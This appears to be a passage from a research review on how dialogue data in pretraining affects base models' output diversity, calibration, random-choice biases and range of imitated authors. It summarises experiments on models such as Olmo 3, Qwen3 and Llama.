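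Under the mixture argument, dialogue data should have hardly any effect on how a base model continues "Once upon a time", because the phrase so clearly belongs to a story. The same base checkpoints could give a different result on a bare request for a story, so varied continuations of "Once upon a time" would not show that large base models stay varied everywhere.

### Mistakes also count as variety

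A model with random weights produces highly varied gibberish, so Guo and colleagues hold that diversity is meaningful only among texts that meet a basic standard of quality. Noise and irrelevant content can raise a semantic diversity score. This is a serious problem for base models, which often go off topic or fail to answer an instruction.

For tasks with right or wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed the mean pairwise distance among all 16 outputs and among only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base checkpoint scored 0.411 on all outputs and 0.123 on correct ones. The final Instruct model scored 0.093 and 0.091. Nearly all of the base checkpoint's apparent advantage in diversity came from programs that did not work.

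On GSM8K, by contrast, restricting the comparison to correct answers lowered the base checkpoint's distance from 0.172 to 0.135, while the Think model's stayed at about 0.05. More than half of the loss of variety on mathematics problems therefore remained after removing errors, as did most of the loss on instructions with checkable format rules. The correct-only figure may understate the base checkpoint's variety, because it includes only problems with at least two correct outputs, and for a weaker model those are the easier ones.

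The remaining variety is useful. Taking the most common answer among 16 samples raised the base checkpoint's GSM8K score from 56 to 80 per cent, but added only 0.4 points for the Think model, whose samples were mostly repeats of each other.

Stories can't be filtered for correctness. The base checkpoint's stories were far more varied than those of the final Think and Instruct models, with a distance of 0.54 compared with 0.20 for both. However, GPT-4.1 mini, as judge, preferred these two models' stories to the base checkpoint's about 97 per cent of the time. A chat model may favour the style of other chat models, but a gap of that size suggests that many of the base checkpoint's stories were bad. Nobody has measured how varied the others are.

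Variety in wording can also be a misleading measure of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues used EAD, a lexical metric that adjusts for length by dividing the number of distinct word sequences by the number expected from random draws. On stories, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base checkpoint to 0.80 for the Think model, while semantic distance fell by almost two thirds. They conclude that post-trained models express similar content in varied words. But repetition within a single output also lowers EAD, and base models often get stuck repeating themselves at low temperatures, so part of the rise may come from less repetition.

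Another metric uses a classifier that detects whether one text implies or contradicts another. A score of 1 is neutral, and higher scores mean contradiction. On stories, the score hardly changed, at 1.16 for the base checkpoint, 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct. Stories can be similar overall and still have conflicting details.

### A baseline that already includes mid-training

All of these percentages are relative to Olmo 3's base checkpoint, which comes after mid-training on data that included instructions and thinking traces. They therefore exclude any effect of mid-training on variety. If mid-training had reduced the mean pairwise distance from 0.40 to 0.32, a loss of one fifth, the percentages for the later stages would be the same, but the Think model's total loss since before mid-training would be 70 per cent. Mid-training could equally have left variety unchanged or increased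 it.

The same limit applies to the released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models that Springer and colleagues tested. Their samples were much more varied than those of the post-trained versions, but this shows only that the base models still had some of the variety that post-training can remove.

### Metaphors from base models

Fortier and colleagues looked for convergence in the base checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. They used metaphors because earlier work had found chat models' metaphors strikingly similar, and because the main image in a metaphor is usually easy to identify. For each of five topics and each type of prompt, they drew 100 samples at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

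The plain prompt introduced a metaphor about the topic and ended mid-sentence, for example after "time is". The few-shot prompt listed three familiar metaphors (life is a journey, love is a battlefield, anger is a fire) and then ended in the same way. The third prompt was the plain prompt with an assistant cue, "Sure! Happy to help.", added at the beginning.

In all three models, the assistant cue produced the most similar metaphors by embedding similarity. The most common image for each topic is shown below with its share of the samples.

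| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Four words typical of an assistant were enough to make a base model's samples markedly more alike. Differences in training can't explain this, because the comparison is between prompts given to the same model. The mixture argument predicts this pattern for a model that has learned to continue both web text and narrow assistant text.

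Some of the variety under the plain prompt was of little use. Many completions did not name a single image, and the researchers' program often failed to find one. One Llama completion called nostalgia "a form of schizophrenia". The assistant cue may have raised similarity partly by keeping the model on task, so the loss of variety among good metaphors is probably smaller than the change in similarity suggests.

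Fortier and colleagues also noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge than the other two models, "possibly reflecting greater exposure to instruct-like samples during pretraining". This explanation is a conjecture based on comparing model families. Qwen3's training data did include model-written instructions, but it also had about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3's and far more synthetic text of other kinds, and either difference might have had the same effect.

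The table also gives the conjecture little support. Averaged over the five topics, the most common image accounts for 41 per cent of Qwen3's samples, 46 per cent of Olmo 3's and 44 per cent of Llama 3.1's. If more instruction data led to narrower assistant-style answers, Qwen3 would probably have the highest figure, but it has the lowest. Five topics are too few to rule the idea out. More instruction data might also make a base model switch to assistant-style answers sooner without making those answers narrower.

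### Does fine-tuning only reveal existing preferences?

Fortier and colleagues ran a matched experiment on the Llama 3.1 base checkpoint to find out where the convergence comes from. They fine-tuned it on 950 examples from LIMA, a small collection of carefully chosen instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors that taught the format. None of these metaphors used the five test topics or the images expected for them. After this training, the most common image for a topic still made up 39 per cent of the samples on average.

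The researchers then repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic. When the extra metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's average share of samples rose to 69 per cent. When it used the sixth most common image, the image appeared in only 1 to 12 per cent of samples. The model did not pick up food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich or doubt as a piece of old sushi, even though the test prompt had the same wording as the training example.

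They conclude from this that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their follow-up limits that claim, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training set. Seven copies are less than 1 per cent of the set, and a large collection of chatbot answers could easily repeat a favourite phrase at that rate.

Only some of the base checkpoint's most common images also remained the most common after fine-tuning. Under the assistant cue, Llama's most common images were river for time and shadow for doubt, and both stayed the same. The most common image changed from bridge to map for language, from time machine to photograph for nostalgia, and from light to compass for hope. The researchers suggest that a base model holds several competing associations and that prompts or fine-tuning data determine which one appears.

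### Human clichés or chatbot text

Fortier and colleagues take their results as evidence that convergence originates in pretraining and may arise naturally from the way language models learn. But the base checkpoints they tested reflect all training before post-training, which for Olmo 3 and Qwen3 certainly included model-written instructions and answers. Any of the three models may also have learned from chatbot text on the web. The experiments therefore cannot distinguish preferences learned from human writing from those learned from dialogue data. The researchers acknowledge that they did not analyse the pretraining corpora directly, though they mention a preliminary finding that an image's frequency in the corpora does not by itself predict convergence.

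Two of their other results favour human writing as a source of the convergence. First, the convergence did not require an assistant cue. When the few-shot prompt used another set of well-known metaphors as examples, 99 per cent of the completions for time were "river" or "thief". Second, the completions varied with the examples. With less conventional examples, the combined share of "river" and "thief" fell to 29 per cent, and the remaining completions included 26 different images. Examples drawn from nature led to images such as mist, seeds and fog. A good model of human text should behave this way, because a list of clichés usually continues with another cliché.

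The researchers also printed one answer from each of six post-trained Olmo 3 checkpoints to a request for a metaphor about time, and in all six, time is a river. Under the assistant cue, the Olmo 3 base checkpoint produced "thief" 85 per cent of the time. If it had copied this preference from chatbot answers in its training data, "river" would have been more likely. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the prompts were worded differently and there were only six post-trained answers.

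The effect of the assistant cue is harder to explain by human writing alone. People sometimes open a reply with "Sure! Happy to help.", and those who do may also favor conventional metaphors, but since late 2022 chatbots have probably written much of the text that begins this way. Running the same three prompts on a base model trained only on older text would help test this. If the assistant cue still narrowed the range of that model's metaphors, dialogue data could not be the cause.

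### Chat templates

The assistant cue in this experiment was a short phrase. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested full chat templates in *The Price of Format*, though only on instruction-tuned models. They gave five such models each task twice, once in the model's usual template and once as a bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of story openings, the average pairwise distance between Llama 3 Instruct's outputs doubled without the template, from 0.19 to 0.38. When they asked a model for 1,024 random news items, the templated prompt produced mostly science stories, while the bare one also produced stories about sport, health and politics.

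Replacing the template's special tokens with meaningless markers in the same layout restored little variety. Removing the special tokens but keeping plain-text labels for the user and assistant restored more, though still much less than using the bare instruction. With the template, the model's probabilities were also more concentrated from the early tokens on, and raising the temperature increased variety less.

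Base checkpoints have not had the fine-tuning that gave these templates their effect, so the numbers do not apply to them. The finding about plain-text labels is still relevant, because people often use such labels when prompting base models for answers. Removing the template can also lower accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template, and its GSM8K score fell from 39 to 24 per cent when they tested it without the template.

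Yun and colleagues used this smaller model in a matched comparison of two formats for dialogue data. They fine-tuned it on the Tülu 3 SFT dataset, once with a chat template and once with plain instructions and answers. An expanded version of this dataset went into Olmo 3's mid-training. The table gives the mean pairwise distance on three story tasks and two sets of questions.

| Training format | Prompt format | WritingPrompts | ROCStory | Story Cloze | ELI5 questions | Natural Questions |
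|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Template | Plain | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Plain | Plain | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

If the mixture argument is right, a template should keep the effect of dialogue data mostly to templated prompts, whereas plain dialogue data should also affect plain prompts. The story tasks fit this prediction. With plain prompts, the model trained on plain dialogues was between 5 and 16 per cent less varied than the one trained with a template. On the questions, the model trained with a template was the less varied of the two. These mixed results come from one small model, with no figure for the untuned base checkpoint, so they do not settle whether removing the template from Olmo 3's instruction data made that data more likely to affect ordinary prompts.

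In another version, a third of the fine-tuning data was ordinary text without any template. This barely increased variety under templated prompts, as expected from the mixture argument for prompts with special tokens.

### Before and after mid-training

The most direct check would be to compare the diversity of a model's samples just before and just after mid-training, but no one appears to have published this measurement. In related work from 2024, Guo and colleagues noted that little was known about how diversity develops over pretraining checkpoints, and set out to track it through pretraining, SFT and preference tuning.

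The earlier work measured diversity across inputs, which can stay high even if a model gives almost the same answer each time it sees a given prompt. According to Karouzos and colleagues, this may be one reason the earlier work found that SFT had a minimal effect on diversity, while their own per-input measurements showed an average loss of 62 per cent for the Think model. A comparison around mid-training would need several samples per prompt, for both chat-like prompts and other prompts.

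## Whether a base model's probabilities match real frequencies

A model's samples can be varied but still come in the wrong proportions. For example, a model that gives heads and tails equal probability is too varied if the coin lands heads nine times in ten. Calibration therefore has to be measured against a target, which depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a fair coin flip, the target is the stated distribution, half heads and half tails. If it asks a factual question, the target is the truth, so answers given a probability of 0.7 should be correct 70% of the time. If it is the opening of a story or an article, the target is how often people continue such text in each possible way.

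A model's probabilities can match human text without matching a uniform distribution or the facts. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) cites psychological surveys in which 28.4 per cent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number between 0 and 9. A model that gave 7 this probability would match human text but not a uniform distribution. A model that repeats a popular misconception as often as people write it matches the text but gets the fact wrong. Pretraining directly trains a model only to match text. Whether the model also chooses evenly and answers correctly depends on how often the text does so.

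### Random numbers and games

Random choice is a convenient test because the right probabilities are easy to work out. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's Llama Instruct and with three models post-trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, one after SFT, one after DPO and one after the full recipe, which includes reinforcement learning. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers.

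The base checkpoints did not produce numbers uniformly, but the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times further from uniform, measured by a chi-squared score that is zero when all numbers are equally common. Llama Instruct answered "7" most of the time. The base checkpoints also answered "7" most often, but by a much smaller margin, so West and Potts suggest that the bias may begin in the base model and that post-training exaggerates it. The larger model was further from uniform than the smaller one in every version, including the base.

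They also asked the models for ten numbers at once. A truly random sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10 contains about 3.2 repeats on average, and only about one in 650 such sequences has none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base checkpoints, as it is for truly random draws, and zero for every post-trained model.

The model played two games against a program that had access to the model's probabilities. In rock paper scissors, the program always played the move that beats the model's most probable move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most probable hiding place. A player choosing uniformly at random would average a net score (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses) of 0 in rock paper scissors and 71.4 in hide and seek.

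| Test | Size | Base | Tülu SFT | Tülu DPO | Tülu full | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, chi-squared | 8B | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 | 115.1 |
| Number sequences, chi-squared | 70B | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 43.6 |
| Rock paper scissors, net score | 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 | −36.9 |
| Rock paper scissors, net score | 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
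| Hide and seek, net score | 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 | −13.0 |
| Hide and seek, net score | 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

The base checkpoints did best in both games but were still predictable. In rock paper scissors, their most probable move typically had a probability near one half instead of one third. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu models seem to beat the base checkpoint on number sequences, but this score only measures how often each number appears overall, so a model can score well by avoiding repeats even though its sequence isn't random.

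The SFT column is the most relevant to dialogue data in pretraining, because Tülu SFT uses the same next-token training and some of the same data as Olmo 3's mid-training. The models lost only 4 to 6 points after SFT in rock paper scissors, but 45 to 52 in hide and seek. Training on dialogue can therefore make choices much more predictable, even without preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. It is unknown how much of this effect would remain if dialogue made up 6 per cent of the mix, as in Olmo 3.

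### Number preferences in base checkpoints

Counting samples shows large biases but blurs small ones. With 100 samples and 30 numbers to choose from, each number should appear about three times, and chance alone changes these counts considerably. Ansari calculated the probabilities directly. For each integer n from 1 to N, the calculation is

P(n) = Σ p(v | prompt) · p(stop | prompt, v),

where the sum runs over two spellings v of the number, with and without a space in front. The stopping term is necessary because "1" is also the beginning of "17". Ansari then divided by the total over all N integers, to get the distribution among valid answers, and measured its distance from uniform:

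D = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|.

This total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform. With 30 numbers, it ranges from 0 to 0.967.

Of the 18 open models in the study, 15 gave usable answers in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. With 30 numbers to choose from, tuning increased the distance from uniform in all 15. For Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966 because the tuned model put nearly all of the probability on the number 17. Top-p sampling at 0.95 typically changed the distribution by only 0.035, so the concentration was already in the models' own probabilities.

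This comparison of base and tuned models used somewhat different prompts for each. The base checkpoints continued a list of two questions with answers, while the tuned models received a chat template with "Answer:" already filled in. The format may explain some of the difference, but probably not a change as large as Gemma's.

Some preferences exist before post-training. Base checkpoints gave the lowest and highest numbers only 0.3 to 0.6 times the probability of an average number in between, and tuned models almost never produced them. The base prompt included two example answers, 4 and 9, neither of which was at the end of its range, and this may have encouraged the base checkpoints' avoidance of the extremes. With 100 numbers, all 16 usable base checkpoints also slightly preferred odd numbers, by a median factor of 1.16.

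Base checkpoints did not avoid round numbers, however. When there were 100 numbers to choose from, multiples of 10 (excluding 100) got 92 per cent of the share a uniform distribution would give them in the base checkpoints, and close to none in the tuned models. Round-number avoidance is therefore a possible marker of chatbot influence. If dialogue data had passed chatbots' number habits on to base models, the base checkpoints should show some of this avoidance. But the 92 per cent figure is a median over 16 checkpoints, so it could hide avoidance confined to one model family.

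Distance from uniform differs between families. The table gives each base checkpoint's distance with 30 numbers, followed by its most probable number in brackets.

| Family | Distance from uniform (most probable number) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.360 (15); 1.5B: 0.498 (17); 3B: 0.235 (17); 7B: 0.110 (22) |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 0.225 (17); 1.7B: 0.445 (17); 4B: 0.196 (15); 8B: 0.475 (17) |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 0.276 (15); 3B: 0.079 (12); 8B: 0.107 (25) |
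| Gemma 2 and 3 | 1B: 0.178 (30); 2B: 0.106 (20); 4B: 0.135 (5) |
| OLMo 2 | 7B: 0.063 (19) |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B: 0.145 (17) |

The eight Qwen checkpoints have an average distance of 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the other eight. Seven of the Qwen checkpoints most often produce 15 or 17, and one of these two numbers is also the most probable in 10 of the 15 tuned models. One would expect this if Qwen's base models had picked up some chatbot behaviour from model-written instructions.

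Other comparisons in the table weaken that explanation. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters is as close to uniform as the Llama model of similar size. Qwen3 is closer to uniform than Qwen2.5 at three of the four comparable sizes and much further only at the largest, even though training on text written by Qwen2.5 models might be expected to make it less uniform. OLMo 2, whose mid-training pool included FLAN, is the most uniform of all. The OLMo 2 result suggests that instruction data does not in itself skew random choice. But FLAN consists of benchmark tasks, which are unlikely to teach a model how a chatbot picks a number, so the result doesn't test the effect of modern chat transcripts.

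### Measuring calibration to the truth

For factual answers, the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90 per cent confidence and 78 per cent of these are correct. It gives the other half with 60 per cent confidence and 57 per cent are correct. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.03, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.075.

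A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is uninformative. In this example, 67.5 per cent of all answers are correct, so a model that gave every answer a confidence of 67.5 per cent would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note this weakness and add that ECE depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), avoids both problems. The original model scores 0.216 and the constant-confidence model scores 0.219. Lower is better, so the Brier score slightly favours the original model, whose confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

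Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including Olmo 3 and Qwen3, and found none. We therefore can't tell from these reports whether calibration changed when the developers added dialogue data.

### What instruction tuning does to answers

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base checkpoints with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave the letters A to D, and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options. They tested the tuned models both with and without the chat template, which separates the effect of training from that of the format.

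| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

In the reported results, tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template raised it by a further 2.74 points. Tuning roughly tripled the average ECE, and the template increased it by another 14 per cent. Tuning also raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, and the template by 1.1.

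This comparison of training stages shows that post-training harms calibration, but it does not show that dialogue data in pretraining does. The base column, which compares model families, gives no sign of such harm. The two Qwen3 checkpoints have the lowest errors of the six, although their training data includes model-written instructions. Exam-style questions in that data might have helped, since predicting the letter of the right answer is ordinary next-token prediction.

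A base model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still state its confidence poorly in words. Base checkpoints had an average ECE of 0.10 when they were asked whether a given answer was true and their confidence was read from the probability of "true", but 0.39 when they were asked for a percentage. A base model writes a percentage as it would any other continuation of the prompt, so the figure need not reflect the probabilities it gave the answers.

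Tuned models also assigned more confidence to an answer when the prompt attributed it to the assistant than when it attributed it to the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. People often label a speaker "Assistant" when they use a base model to answer questions. If dialogue data teaches a base model to continue such text like a tuned model, the label alone could make it overconfident. Researchers could test this by changing only the speaker label.

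### Why next-token training can calibrate whole answers

Multiple-choice tests reduce an answer to a single letter, but a free answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration over meanings. They gave a model five examples and a question, drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if its accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level, so that answers with 70 per cent confidence are correct 70 per cent of the time.

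In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base checkpoints were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The models came from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and those with under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base checkpoint and the one with SFT alone were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO.

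Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose that when a model gives its main answer a probability of 70 per cent, that answer is correct only 60 per cent of the time. If the loss counts only whether the main answer is correct, it averages 0.696 on these questions, and lowering the probability to 60 per cent would reduce it to 0.673. Training to minimise this loss should therefore make such adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds these adjustments, and support the assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

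To make the correction, a network must be able to predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem that takes many steps to solve. Base checkpoints became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others.

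Mid-training may also affect calibration indirectly. Developers now include worked reasoning in the data, and a base model trained on it may reason where an older one would have answered at once. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt called for a single word. They excluded these long responses to mathematics questions from the short-answer results, so their finding that base checkpoints are well calibrated on short answers does not cover some of the behaviour a user would see.

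DPO and reinforcement learning do not minimise next-token loss, so the theory does not predict calibration after them. Pretraining uses the same loss on dialogue data as on other text, and the theory also covers mixtures. A model trained on two kinds of text should be calibrated on each if it can easily tell which kind it is continuing and can predict its own distribution over answers, which agrees with the mixture formula. Where a context could belong to either kind, calibration on the whole mix does not ensure calibration on either part.

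A base model can also match the frequencies in dialogue text and still be overconfident about the truth. Suppose a chat model answers a set of hard questions, giving its favourite answer to each 95 per cent of the time, but that answer is right on only 70 per cent of the questions. Suppose people on the web give the same answer 70 per cent of the time. If a context has a 5 per cent chance of being chat-model dialogue and is otherwise web text, a base model that fits this corpus perfectly gives the answer a probability of 71 per cent. If the chance of dialogue is 91 per cent, the probability rises to 93 per cent, though the answer is still right only 70 per cent of the time. Further training on the same data would not correct this, because the overconfidence lowers the loss on the chat model's text.

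The harm in this example depends on the answers in the transcripts being less reliable than their consistency suggests. Answers that developers have checked, or copied from good documents, should do less damage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues, which found that synthetic data was one of the main causes of poor calibration in instruction tuning. That finding fits this account, but it again concerns post-training.

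### Supervised training can do harm without reinforcement learning

Calibration can worsen if the training data changes too much, even when the loss function stays the same. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied only supervised fine-tuning to three base checkpoints, using either OpenHermes, a public set of instructions and answers, or a mixture from Tülu 3. They measured ECE on multilingual versions of MMLU. The table shows results on GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages.

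| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tülu 3 | Tülu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Supervised training on dialogue without smoothing raised the calibration error in all six cases, mostly because the models became more confident while their accuracy improved only slightly. The error rose even for languages unlikely to appear in the fine-tuning data, such as Yoruba, where confidence increased but accuracy did not. On MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages, the error rose for Gemma and Llama but fell for Mistral, from 0.150 to about 0.13 with either dataset.

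This result is compatible with the better calibration of the SFT version of Mistral 7B in Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison, since Mistral was also the least affected model here. The theory predicts calibration only on the kind of text that a model trained on, and a few datasets of English instructions do not represent exam questions in Yoruba. A large, varied pretraining corpus comes much closer to covering them.

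The smoothed columns show that label smoothing easily reduces the harm. This method lowers the training target for the correct token slightly below 100 per cent and spreads the rest over all other tokens. At a smoothing rate of 0.1, it brought the error close to or below the base checkpoint's and barely changed accuracy. The overconfidence therefore depends both on how sharply the model fits the answers and on the answers being dialogues.

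This stage comparison is the closest of these experiments to mid-training on dialogue, because the models differ only in one added phase of next-token training. But that phase contained only dialogue, whereas a mid-training mix also includes other documents, and training on those penalises any overconfidence that spreads beyond chat. The large errors for Gemma 2 show what dialogue data can do on its own, so they are more useful as a warning than as an estimate for base models.

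### Whether a model is as uncertain as human text requires

An ordinary text has no correct answer, and nearly every long continuation is unique, so nobody can count how often each one occurs. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, instead compared two averages. One is the model's entropy, which is its average negative log probability on text it has generated itself. The other is its log loss, the same average on text that people wrote. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

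−E[log p(model's text)] = −E[log p(human text)].

In the earlier example, people write "tea" seven times in ten and "coffee" three times. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 is calibrated, and its entropy and log loss are both 0.61. A model that gives it 0.99 is far too certain, with an entropy of 0.06 and a loss of 1.39. A model that gives it 0.5 has the wrong probabilities but still passes the test, because its entropy and loss are both 0.69. The mistake shows only in the loss, which is higher than the first model's 0.61, so entropy and loss need to be read together.

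Cao and colleagues tested 19 base checkpoints from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 programs, each starting from 128 tokens of human text. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the generated text kept rising. The base checkpoints were therefore too uncertain, and became more so as the text got longer.

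The researchers attribute the rise to accumulated errors. A model must give some probability to a huge number of rare words and ideas. Once it generates one that it hardly saw in training, it has to continue from unfamiliar text, which makes further odd choices more likely. Larger training sets help little, because human text always contains more rare items. So some of the variety in a base model's long samples is a fault. A sample can wander in ways that human writing does not and still count as diverse.

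In this comparison of training stages, instruction tuning reduced this entropy and made the generated text more stable, but it raised the log loss on human text. The largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Lowering the temperature had a similar effect, which Cao and colleagues describe as calibrating at the cost of diversity.

Cao and colleagues also found that in the older Llama 2 and Pythia families, larger models were hardly better calibrated on Wikipedia and stories than smaller ones. In the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, calibration error fell by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in size. On code, it fell by about 37 per cent in the older families and 55 per cent in the newer ones. They speculate that the newer families benefited from different pretraining data, especially a mid-training phase with "higher quality and less diverse data".

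This result comes from comparing model families, and only Pythia's training details are public, so the researchers call for experiments with controlled data mixtures. Even if mid-training does explain the result, the cause could be filtered web pages or code rather than dialogue.

Such an improvement would not prove that mid-training is harmless either. Base models start with too much entropy, so anything that narrows their output can bring their entropy closer to their log loss. If dialogue data reduced entropy by removing nonsense, the loss on human text would stay the same or fall, but if it removed things that people write, the loss would rise, as it did with instruction tuning. This study's prompts would probably not reveal such a rise, because 128 tokens of an encyclopedia article or a story leave little doubt that the text is not a chat.

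## How many kinds of author a base model can imitate

A model that fits human text well on average may still have a small persona range. For example, it might continue blog posts and encyclopedia articles well but continue every old letter in the same stereotyped period style.

Discussions of range often confuse three things: which authors a model can imitate at all, how much context it needs to imitate each one, and which author it imitates by default when the context gives almost no information about who is writing. Suppose a base model calls itself a chatbot when asked its name, but continues a nineteenth-century sailor's letter convincingly. Its default persona is a chatbot. If the same developer's older base models gave ordinary human names, the default has changed. The range may not have changed, because the model can still imitate an author who is nothing like a chatbot. But one letter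 is weak evidence. The model may need a full page of the letter where an older one needed a line, and there may be other authors it can't imitate.

Convincing readers is also a weak standard. In their work on simulating human speakers, Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test published in 2025 in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70 per cent of the time. They point out that a model can win by always giving the most typically human reply, whereas real people give varied replies, some of which seem odd. Similarly, a letter full of nautical clichés might convince readers more easily than a sailor's real letter. A stricter test would take real sailors' letters that were not in the training data and measure how much probability the model gives to what the sailors wrote next.

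### A mixture of hidden authors

The mixture formula for dialogue and web text extends naturally to many authors. Let z stand for the hidden state of whoever is writing, including their personality, mood, beliefs and goals. The probability of a continuation x after a context c is then

p(x | c) = Σ p(z | c) · p(x | c, z),

where the sum runs over all author states. Kang and colleagues write it as an integral and call a model that fits human text in this way a persona mixture model. They build on *Language Models as Agent Models*, in which Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained to predict many people's text comes to represent the state of the author internally.

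In the formula, p(x | c, z) describes how faithfully the model writes as a given author, and the weights p(z | c) describe how strongly the context points to each author. When the context is nearly empty, these weights determine the default persona.

Dialogue data could greatly change which author a base model imitates by default while barely changing the range of authors it can imitate, because likelihood ratios multiply from word to word. Suppose the data makes a chatbot a thousand times more likely, relative to a sailor, than it was before. Ten more words of a letter, each twice as likely to come from the sailor as from the chatbot, would cancel the change. A user who supplies a paragraph would hardly notice the difference, but one who supplies only "Dear Mary," might get a letter that reads as if a chatbot wrote it. The range narrows only if training also makes the model worse at writing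 as the sailor, for instance by overwriting what it learned from old letters.

A short description leaves most of z unspecified. Many people fit "a 35-year-old nurse", so two samples from this context will probably invent different families and opinions. Kang and colleagues stress that this is not an error, since the samples describe two different nurses. In 2024, Moon and several of the same researchers published a way to narrow the choice to roughly one person by putting a long first-person life story before the question. The base model then answered as the narrator. Kang and colleagues use a sample of the person's own conversation for the same purpose.

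They expect instruction tuning to make a model's personality nearly the same whatever the context, though the model still adapts to the context's goals. In p(z | c), the part of z that distinguishes one speaker from another would stop depending on c.

### Three measures of range

Several measures each capture only part of persona range. One, also used for entropy calibration, compares a model's loss on text written by people with its loss on its own samples. Researchers often report both losses as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. A model that has lost the ability to imitate some kinds of author should have low perplexity on its own text and high perplexity on text written by people.

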